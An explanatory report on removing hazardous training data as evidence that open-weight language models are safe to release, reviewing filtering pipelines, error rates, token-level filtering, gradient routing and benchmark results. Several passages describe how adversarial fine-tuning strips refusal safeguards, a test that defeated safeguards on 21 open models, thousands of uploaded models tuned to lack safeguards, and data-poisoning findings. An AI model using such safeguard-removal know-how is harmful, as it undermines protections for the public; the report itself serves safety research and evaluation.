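# Filtering hazardous training data as evidence that an open-weight AI model is safe to release

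## What a filtering claim says

A large language model is a program that produces text. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the program predicts its training text well. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, but anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model without asking or telling the developer. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers withhold the training data and training code (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Outsiders can therefore examine the model but not the data it was trained on.

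A filtering claim is a developer's statement that it removed hazardous material, usually about biology, chemistry or hacking, from a model's data before training. Some developers now offer these claims as evidence that an open-weight model is safe to release. Publishing weights is useful because researchers can study the model directly, organisations can keep sensitive records on their own machines, and people can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. But nobody can recall a model after release, because copies survive even if a hosting site takes it down. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has to judge its safety correctly before release, so the evidence available then matters a great deal.

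### Three stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text and computing. It runs for weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, and gives the model a broad stock of information from text across the internet. Mid-training, also called annealing, is a shorter run on selected text, with a larger share of high-quality and specialist material. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason in steps, use tools and refuse some requests. Bengio and colleagues describe only pretraining and post-training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering, treats mid-training as a separate stage. The researchers trained their own models on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and then 50 billion in annealing.

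The division between pretraining and mid-training can affect what a filtering claim covers. A developer could remove virology papers from the pretraining data, then include them in the specialist text used for mid-training. A claim that the pretraining data was filtered would still be true, even though the model had trained on those papers.

### Why refusals do not last

Developers use post-training to teach a model to decline certain requests, a safeguard most users have encountered. This changes how the model responds but does not remove the knowledge it would have used to answer. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with an earlier description of fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of examples) as a thin "wrapper" around capabilities that remain underneath and that a little more training can revive.

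When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can back up the model's refusals by screening requests and answers, watching for abuse and banning users. It can't do this once someone has downloaded the weights, and that person can also continue training the model. Such adversarial fine-tuning takes very little effort when the only aim is to remove refusals. According to O'Brien and colleagues, it could undo even methods designed to resist it within several hundred steps or fewer, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights on a batch of examples. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one. Even Thinking Machines, which had just released two open-weight models of its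 own, wrote in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusal cannot count as a durable safeguard.

People who want to misuse a model don't need the skill to remove its safeguards themselves, because once one competent person has done so and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, estimated that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had about 7,000 that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

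Removing a model's refusals makes it dangerous only if it has learned something dangerous. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the filtering study the group led, gives the example that a model that has not learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, whereas filtering is meant to keep the model from acquiring it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences now available, on the ground that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned, but warns developers not to rely on it alone. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open weights and so has an interest in a durable defence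 existing.

People who judge releases would also like a better indicator of what a model can do than its size. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model, about a sixth the size of the larger one, scores slightly higher on a competition-mathematics test when both may use tools (98.7% against 97.9%). A model's training data looks like a more direct guide to its capabilities.

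### One sentence from OpenAI

The same model card, the document that a developer publishes alongside a model, contains a typical filtering claim, one sentence long, in the part on pretraining. OpenAI says that to improve the model's safety, it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and that it did this "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", an earlier OpenAI model. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Later in the card, OpenAI repeats the claim in a shorter and slightly weaker form, saying that it removed "certain harmful data" on those subjects.

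In this sentence, OpenAI identifies the stage of filtering, the main subject and the origin of the filter. It does not say what counted as hazardous or how much text it removed, which could be anything from a few thousand documents to most of modern virology. It gives no error rates for hazardous documents the filter missed or harmless ones it removed. It also reports no measured effect, which would require comparing the model with one trained on unfiltered data but otherwise identical, like the one O'Brien and colleagues trained for their study. The sentence does not mention hacking, although OpenAI tested the finished model for dangerous capability in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers, where other safeguards could catch what a filter missed, and OpenAI does not say here whether it tightened the filter for a model that would lack those safeguards.

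OpenAI was not unusual in this. O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements about filtering from several leading developers and found that none said precisely what they had filtered, how much, by what method, or how they had judged the result.

### From "we removed it" to "release is low-risk"

Suppose the claim is perfectly honest. Five questions still stand between it and the conclusion that the model is safe to release.

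1. Did the filter catch the material? Training collections run to hundreds of millions of documents in many languages, so the sorting has to be automatic, and automatic sorting makes mistakes. Tse and colleagues raise a difficulty that comes even before this. Research has not yet established which training text gives rise to which capability, so a developer could filter with great accuracy and be aiming at the wrong documents.

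2. Does the model lack the capability? Thinking Machines offers a hypothesis on which it would. Much of hazardous biology, on this view, rests on specific laboratory findings, which a model picks up from particular documents and could not reach by reasoning. But the company adds that a capable model may be able to re-derive what the filter took out, and it calls the matter an open research question.

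3. Does the lack survive further training? There is no wrapper to peel off a model that never learned something, but anyone with the right texts can try to teach it. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data. Its hope is that the need for such data will stop people who have little of it.

4. Does it matter when the user supplies the information? OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to search the web and open pages, partly so that they could fetch what they had not learned. Filtering limits what is in the weights. As Tse and colleagues point out, it does not prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone feeds to it.

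5. Can anyone else check? Outsiders can test the published weights as much as they like. The training data is another matter, and EleutherAI names two reasons why companies keep quiet about it: competition and the risk of copyright suits.

These claims are not equally strong evidence of safety. If thorough testing shows that a model lacks a capability, it hardly matters how many documents got past the filter. But even a flawless filter doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because the model may be able to work the answer out for itself. Capability is therefore the thing to measure, which is awkward because the most direct test would consist of dangerous questions with dangerous answers.

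### WMDP and the limits of a proxy

Researchers measure hazardous knowledge indirectly with a proxy benchmark, a test of harmless knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind. Studies of filtering repeatedly use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Random guessing scores 25%. Subject specialists wrote the biology part, WMDP-Bio, which has about 1,200 questions. One asks which of several viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. A student of gene therapy would need to know that, and so, presumably, would some people who intend harm. Because the questions are harmless, researchers can publish them with their results, and others can repeat the test.

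O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, so a model that scores 40% may know nothing about the subject. To reduce this problem, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version, with 1,076 questions, that scores each possible answer separately so that the model cannot compare the options.

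Even a clean score on WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge rather than the ability to do harm. A person attempting something dangerous in a laboratory would need help with planning, reading images and, above all, finding out why a procedure had failed. Other tests come closer to measuring whether a model can give that help. For one test in the gpt-oss card, scientists wrote up 52 procedures they had used themselves, introduced errors into them, and asked what had gone wrong. A model could do well on WMDP-Bio and be of no use in finding such errors, so a high score is weak evidence of danger.

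Low scores are better evidence of ignorance, particularly when a model trained the same way on unfiltered data scores much higher. But O'Brien and colleagues drew their filter's word list from a collection of papers that, according to EleutherAI, was also the source of the benchmark's questions. That is a reasonable choice for an experiment, but it means the score could fall further than the wider knowledge it is meant to represent.

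### Low-risk compared with what?

"Low-risk" is ambiguous because it can refer to absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the danger a model poses by itself, judged by the worst someone could do with it. Marginal risk is the danger its release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. OpenAI asked about both for gpt-oss-120b. It asked whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to reach the company's threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. The company answered no to both, but the answers could easily have differed, because a model that is dangerous in absolute terms may add almost no risk if similar models are already available to download.

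Developers find the marginal standard easier to meet, and it has some justification, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equivalent one is already public. Thinking Machines used this standard to justify its own release, concluding that its models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But each release adds to what the next developer may treat as already available, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a substantial increase in total risk.

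Filtering, if it works, lowers a model's absolute risk, but its effect on marginal risk depends on what else people can download. If an unfiltered model of similar ability is already public, anyone looking for hazardous help will use that one, and filtering the new model changes little. The same filter might matter a great deal on a model well ahead of every other open release. It might also slow the accumulation that worries Bengio and colleagues, because a release without the hazardous knowledge does not raise the baseline for the next one.

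## How hazardous text is found and removed

Sequence databases record which organism each entry came from, so developers of protein and genome models can leave out whole families of viruses. Web text has no such labels, so a developer who wants to keep hazardous biology out of a language model has to find it first. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data containing 409,935,485 documents.

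### A word list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built a blocklist using papers that WMDP's creators had collected, of which 24,453 were on the kinds of biology WMDP's questions cover and 66,360 were on biology in general. They took 15,231 papers from the first group and used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary writing. They then used the same model to check whether each term, on its own, had anything to do with biological risk, and dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms, including the names of obscure viruses and terms as broad as "bioinformatics".

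A program searched every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two stayed in the training data without further checks. They made up 91.58% of pretraining documents and 90.64% of mid-training documents. The search is simple enough to run on ordinary processors.

Documents with two or more terms could then go to a classifier, a small model that scores from 0 to 1 how likely each text is to contain the unwanted material. The researchers trained theirs, a version of ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. The WMDP papers are nearly all journal articles, but a web page might present the same facts as a lecture or a set of exam questions, so the researchers used another Llama model to rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the training examples. They set a very low removal threshold of 0.0105. The classifier scored long documents in pieces, and one piece above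 the threshold was enough to exclude the whole document.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two main versions of this pipeline. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The weak filter removes the same pretraining documents but uses both the blocklist and the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

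A model that trains on less text may do worse for that reason alone. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers filled the gaps in the mid-training data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This also kept the share of scientific text about the same. The filtered models trained on some text twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

Running both stages on all the data would add 0.83% to the computing needed to train the model, and the weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% is for generating synthetic examples for the classifier, which a developer could reuse for the next model. The extra computing is therefore a poor reason not to filter.

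### How often the filter was wrong

Recall is the share of unwanted documents that a filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are unwanted. On a test set of 30,330 labelled documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. In other words, it missed about one unwanted document in fifty, and more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Researchers often combine the two numbers into an F1 score:

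F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The blocklist has an F1 of 0.61, and a perfect classifier would score 1. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier can't get a high score by flagging everything. But F1 counts the two equally, and someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should care much more about recall, because discarding a harmless document usually does little harm.

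These test results do not apply to the training data. More than a third of the test documents were unwanted, a far higher share than in ordinary web text, and the blocklist had already flagged the web pages in the test. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure errors on the training data itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They inferred from the models' low WMDP-Bio scores that recall was high enough.

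The researchers checked a small random sample of the documents they had removed and concluded that false positives were probably common. Even the two stages together had removed a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. To find hazardous text that the filter had missed, they would have had to search the other 90% of the collection, where such text is so rare that a small sample might contain none.

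Filtering removed roughly a tenth of the models' training data, including some false positives, but had little effect on most general test scores. O'Brien and colleagues therefore thought that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

The pipeline also worked almost entirely in English. The web collection and the classifier's training examples were in English, and the language of those examples may explain why the classifier removed a harmless English-to-French translation exercise about drought monitoring. A developer with a multilingual collection would need word lists and labelled examples in every major language, or the filter could miss a paper in Russian that it would catch in English.

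### Why the best classifier made the filter worse

Good test scores can mislead even when researchers have several classifiers to choose from. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute searched for names on a list. Another used a "canary" model trained on hazardous text. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document was probably hazardous. The method that needed the most compute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, a written description of what to flag.

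The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they made some. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions to produce harmless documents, and had a version of the model that does not refuse requests answer questions from WMDP to produce hazardous ones. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94.

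Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining collection would have cost too much, so the researchers scanned the collection with the small classifier and tried adding the large one as a second step. The model they trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions, even though filtering was meant to make it do worse and the test scores suggested the second step would help.

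Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real ones. An answer to an exam question stays on one subject, but a real document may contain one hazardous paragraph in forty harmless pages. They also suggest that what counts as harmful is too subtle to define in written instructions, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. The test may also have overstated the large classifier's performance, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sorting documents written by versions of the same model.

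In the end the researchers used the small classifier alone. They read samples of what it had flagged in the real data and found the kind of material they were looking for. This is reassuring about precision but doesn't measure recall, because they read only text the classifier had flagged.

One study reports results for a threshold of 0.939, while O'Brien and colleagues used 0.0105. The second threshold is about ninety times lower, but this doesn't show that the filter was stricter, because different classifiers can give the same document very different scores. An outsider can interpret a threshold only if the developer also gives the error rates at that threshold.

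### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard or keep an otherwise harmless long article that contains a few hazardous sentences. Even those few sentences may affect what a model learns. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from scraps of it inside English documents, as one reason to filter individual tokens.

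Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They therefore used medicine as the forget domain (the subject a filter is meant to keep from the model) and counted biology as part of the retain domain (what the filter is meant to leave intact). They tried two ways of filtering tokens:

- With loss masking, the model still sees the medical tokens as context for the words around them, but training does not adjust its weights to predict them. The text stays coherent, though the model may still learn something about medicine from reading it.
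- With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it. This blocks more of the medical content but leaves holes in the surrounding text.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters (weights) after removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens from the training data. Among models with equally little medical knowledge, those trained with token filtering were better at biology.

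Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and the researchers kept 600 of them. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these 600 features. Neighbouring tokens then also counted if they activated even one, so that the label covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

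This was too slow for a whole training collection, so the researchers used it to label 8.2 million tokens and trained a faster classifier on those. The classifier combined two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. It reached an F1 of 0.894, against 0.812 for a classifier based on a standard ModernBERT-Large. Their document classifier scored 0.941, yet filtering by document gave worse results than filtering by token. The document and token scores are not comparable, because F1 only measures how well each classifier reproduces the labels for its own task.

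Rathi and Radford also flipped some labels at random to see how much mistakes matter. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and even a small increase from that error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the threshold, which removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left, but with some loss of general performance.

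Labels that took little work to produce were less of a problem than wrong ones. Labelling whole sentences or documents, and giving every token inside the same label, made the resulting filters only slightly worse. In another test, a strong token classifier trained on the output of a weak one outperformed the weak one. A strong document classifier trained the same way did worse than the weak classifier that had labelled its training data.

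Tse and colleagues raised the difficulty of knowing which text produces a capability, and even perfect labels would not remove it. Rathi and Radford accept that some influential passages may get through the filter because nothing in them looks medical.

### What "we filtered" leaves out

A hypothetical example shows how a filter's error rates affect the result. Suppose a developer has 400 million documents, of which 1 in 1,000, or 400,000, are hazardous. A filter with 95% recall finds 380,000 of these and misses 20,000. If its false-positive rate is 1%, meaning that it flags 1% of harmless documents by mistake, the developer also discards about 4 million harmless documents. More than 90% of the removed documents are then harmless, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1.

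The developer could move the threshold in either direction. The figures in this table are also invented:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents discarded | Share of collection removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 0.1% | 160,000 | about 400,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 20,000 | about 4 million | 1.1% |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 4,000 | about 20 million | 5.1% |

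A developer could truthfully say "We filtered the data for hazardous content" for every row of the table, although the lenient setting leaves in forty times as many hazardous documents as the strict one. Knowing how much the developer removed is of limited help, because a bad classifier can discard 5% of a collection and still miss most of the hazardous part. To judge the filter, an outsider needs to know its recall and false-positive rate at the threshold the developer used, and whether the developer measured them on real training data or on something easier.

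A filter that removes a large share of hazardous documents may remove a smaller share of hazardous facts, because the same finding often appears in many documents and survives if the filter misses even one. If 20 documents report a finding, and the filter catches each with 95% probability independently of the others, the chance that it catches all 20 is only 36%. In practice, similar documents tend to pass or fail together, so the true chance could be a good deal higher, but some facts will still remain in the training data.

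Nobody knows how many hazardous documents a filter can miss before it has missed too many. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite research which found that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and their training data grow. If the same is true of hazardous text, a filter that catches a fixed percentage of it becomes less adequate as collections grow, because it misses more documents.

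### Confining what filters miss

If the filter misses a hazardous document, the model trains on it like any other. Several research groups have therefore changed the training process so that missed documents matter less.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removes medical text from the training data and then uses some of it to weaken the model's medical knowledge. A classifier ranks documents by medical content, and the researchers remove the highest-ranked ones until they have cut 20% of the tokens. Once every 50 training steps, they adjust the model's weights to make it worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The resulting models were worse at medical text in general, not just at those documents, and medical knowledge was harder to restore than after filtering alone. The model still learns from medical documents that the classifier ranked too low to be removed.

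Gradient routing instead lets the model learn the unwanted material, but in a part of the network that the developer can delete. After each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight so that the model predicts the text better. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these changes to steer learning from text labelled hazardous into a chosen group of neurons, which they delete after training.

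A developer with labels good enough for this could simply use them to filter the data. Cloud and colleagues argue that their method can also help with hazardous text the labels miss, through an effect they call absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned from the labelled text, they also help to predict similar text that nobody labelled. The model then makes fewer errors on that text, so the rest of the network learns less from it. Much of what the model learns from text the classifier missed should therefore end up in the part that the developer deletes.

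One experiment compared gradient routing with filtering, using a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of simple children's stories. The goal was to remove what the model had learned from stories about forests and trees. When every such story was labelled, filtering was the best at keeping the model from relearning this material after it was retrained on a few of those stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than filtering, though it made the model worse at the other stories.

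A larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, had a less clear-cut result. Cloud and colleagues routed the learning from just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into chosen neurons, then deleted those neurons. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by 1.69 on the WMDP biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two of the biology papers, the increases fell to 0.18 on the biology papers and 0.03 on web text. The remaining damage was small but mostly in biology, as intended.

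Shilov and colleagues refined the method and measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the knowledge to be removed, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up knowing only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of less than 1%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

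In their more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and included its natural mistakes. At any given level of general performance, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering out the biology articles, either alone or along with those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needed about 5% to 6% more computing, far more than O'Brien and colleagues used for filtering.

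*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give each hazardous subject its own removable module. The researchers added four small modules to a model with 800 million parameters, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for specialised code, the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, and about half the time it also trains the shared part of the network. The developer can switch each module on or off separately. When all the text on these subjects was labelled, switching the modules off worked about as well as filtering. It also needed one training run, whereas filtering needed five to produce five models with different combinations of knowledge.

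When Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels, the modules did clearly better than filtering. The researchers measure what a model has learned about a subject as the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. On the subjects they were trying to remove, the fraction was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for the modules. Even a good method would not bring it to zero, because a model gets better at predicting virology papers partly by learning English, which no method should remove.

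Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the hazardous modules before publishing a model's weights. They tested models of up to 5 billion parameters, and even at the largest size, deleting the modules gave results close to those of filtering, but the leading open-weight models are much larger. All of these experiments need some correct labels, and no arrangement of modules can cleanly separate two subjects that rely on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation.

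## What filtered language models no longer know

A filtered model may score low on hazardous questions only because it was too small or too briefly trained to learn the answers. To test whether the filter worked, researchers compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. Few groups have published such comparisons, since each one means paying for pretraining at least twice.

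### Biology before and after filtering

The most detailed comparison is in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens. Each run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the runs cost $476,000.

To test whether filtering keeps a model from learning hazardous biology, the researchers needed an unfiltered model that had learned some. They therefore put more scientific text than usual into the mid-training data and trained until the unfiltered model could answer half of the questions in WMDP-Bio. It scored 52.8%, compared with 41.2% for the model with the weak filter and 39.9% for the model with the strong filter.

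Both filtered models score well above chance, but clues in the wording account for part of every WMDP score. The three larger models scored 55%, 51% and 50% when shown only the answer options. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly this way, and the fairer 868-question version leaves those out.

The version that scores each answer separately is a fill-in test. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted it for length, and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as one with "Both A and C" as an option.

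| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions | 1,076 fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |

The strongly filtered model scored at chance on the fill-in test, and the weakly filtered model came close to that. Both models still scored nine or ten points above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions.

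Some of those nine or ten points probably still come from wording. A question stayed among the 868 if even one of the three larger models got it wrong when shown only the answer options. The larger models' overall scores imply that they could still answer about 34%, 29% and 27% of the 868 that way. The filtered models saw the questions too and scored 34% and 35%. O'Brien and colleagues describe their best results as near chance. That is true of the fill-in test and may be true of the knowledge behind the multiple-choice scores, but those scores themselves are not near chance.

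The researchers tested whether the filter had simply removed text that looked like exams, leaving the models bad at taking tests. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points.

The filtered models might also have had the knowledge but been unable to use it without help. To test this, the researchers put 16 solved questions in the prompt and searched for a string of characters that made correct answers more likely. Neither method made the filtered models match the unfiltered one, and the filtered models improved little on the fill-in test.

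By these measures, though, filtering was no better than circuit breaking, a good post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the fill-in test. If users could only ask questions, a developer would have little reason to prefer filtering. Developers of open-weight models have a reason to prefer it because users can also retrain those models.

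### Side effects and chance

The unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four standard tests of general ability, the strongly filtered one 55.5% and the weakly filtered one 57.9%. One of the tests, MMLU, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%, while the weak filter left it almost unchanged at 44.8%.

The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The weakly filtered model scored 54.1% on it, and the unfiltered model scored 47.1%. Removing virology is unlikely to help a model finish passages, so the difference may come from the replacement documents or from chance variation between training runs. Scores on some tests can apparently change by several points for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge.

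The fall in the biology scores is much less likely to be due to chance. O'Brien and colleagues trained four models with different combinations of the two filters. All four scored 34% to 37% on the 868 multiple-choice questions and 24% to 27% on the fill-in test, well below the unfiltered model on both.

These models are weak by current standards, and the researchers did not give them the post-training that makes a model useful as an assistant. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a particular set of facts, but not what would happen with a model that could answer nearly all of the WMDP-Bio questions or work out answers it had never read.

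### How a drop of 2.9 points became 33%

Anthropic ran a similar experiment and reported a less dramatic result. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, giving both members of a pair the same number of documents. They report their main result for a "medium" model, without saying how large that is. It scored 33.7% on WMDP questions without filtering and 30.8% with it. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction, which they get by counting only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing:

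(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing makes sense, but when the unfiltered model scores barely above 25%, a small absolute change becomes a large relative one.

If a model has learned some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, an unfiltered model scoring 33.7% has learned about 12 answers in every 100, and a filtered model scoring 30.8% has learned about 8. On this assumption, filtering removed a third of the learned answers, but the unfiltered model had learned very few.

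Chen and colleagues give each score a margin of ±0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the relative reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The drop of 2.9 points is several times larger than the margins, so the filter probably had an effect, but how confident we can be depends on what the ±0.4 covers, which the researchers do not explain. They also tried several thresholds for removing documents, and this result comes from one at which no harmless ability fell significantly. Picking one result from several may slightly overstate how well the method works.

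Anthropic's filtered model scored 2.9 points lower than its unfiltered model on a set of WMDP questions. This drop can support the claim that removing hazardous documents makes a model know less about hazardous subjects, but not that the filtered model lacks a dangerous capability, because there is no sign that the unfiltered model had one. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, higher than either model scored on Anthropic's questions.

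With the same formula, the results for *Deep Ignorance* vary widely by test. The strong filter removed 46% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the full set of questions, 47% on the 868 less guessable ones, and all of it on the fill-in test. A developer's claim that filtering "cut hazardous knowledge by half" therefore means little without the name of the test and both models' scores.

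### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford could measure a larger effect in medicine, their stand-in domain, because even small models can learn some of it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared document filtering with both kinds of token filtering, removal and loss masking.

Their main measure is loss, or prediction error, on medical papers, biology papers, and papers on other subjects. Since a loss figure means little by itself, they converted it into an *effective compute slowdown*:

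slowdown = C / C′

C is the compute used to train the filtered model, and C′ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Rathi and Radford estimate C′ by fitting a line to the unfiltered models' results.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The token-removal model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. Both kinds of filtering had larger effects on larger models, because unfiltered models improved faster at medicine than filtered ones as they grew.

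These slowdowns can also be expressed as differences in model size. When developers increase the training data in proportion to the model, as Rathi and Radford did, training compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 then makes a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with 330 million. A slowdown of 7,000 makes it about as good as an unfiltered one with 21 million. That is smaller than the smallest model they describe training, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extrapolating beyond the models they measured.

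Large slowdowns can also come from modest differences in loss. Loss tends to fall slowly as computing grows, often in a pattern close to

loss = a × C^(−b)

where a and b are constants and b is small. The filtered model's loss is then higher than the unfiltered model's by a factor of slowdown^b. If b were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 19% higher, and a slowdown of 7,000 a loss 56% higher. That would still be a big difference between language models, but nobody should read 7,000 as meaning that the filtered model is 7,000 times less knowledgeable, or 7,000 times safer.

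Loss is an average over every token in a text, including words that carry no medical information. A model could be dangerous because of a handful of facts, which would barely affect the average. Loss also favours token filtering, because masking means the model is not trained on the predictions that loss measures. Rathi and Radford point this out, and so they also tested their largest models on exam questions and open questions.

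The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the US licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on other subjects. Document filtering lowered scores on some of the medical exams less than token filtering did, which fits its smaller slowdown.

The open questions were health questions that people often search for online, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made the answers much less relevant and coherent. Correctness fell by a factor of 10 according to the paper's text, and by a factor of up to 20 according to a figure caption. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Others gave fluent answers that were entirely false.

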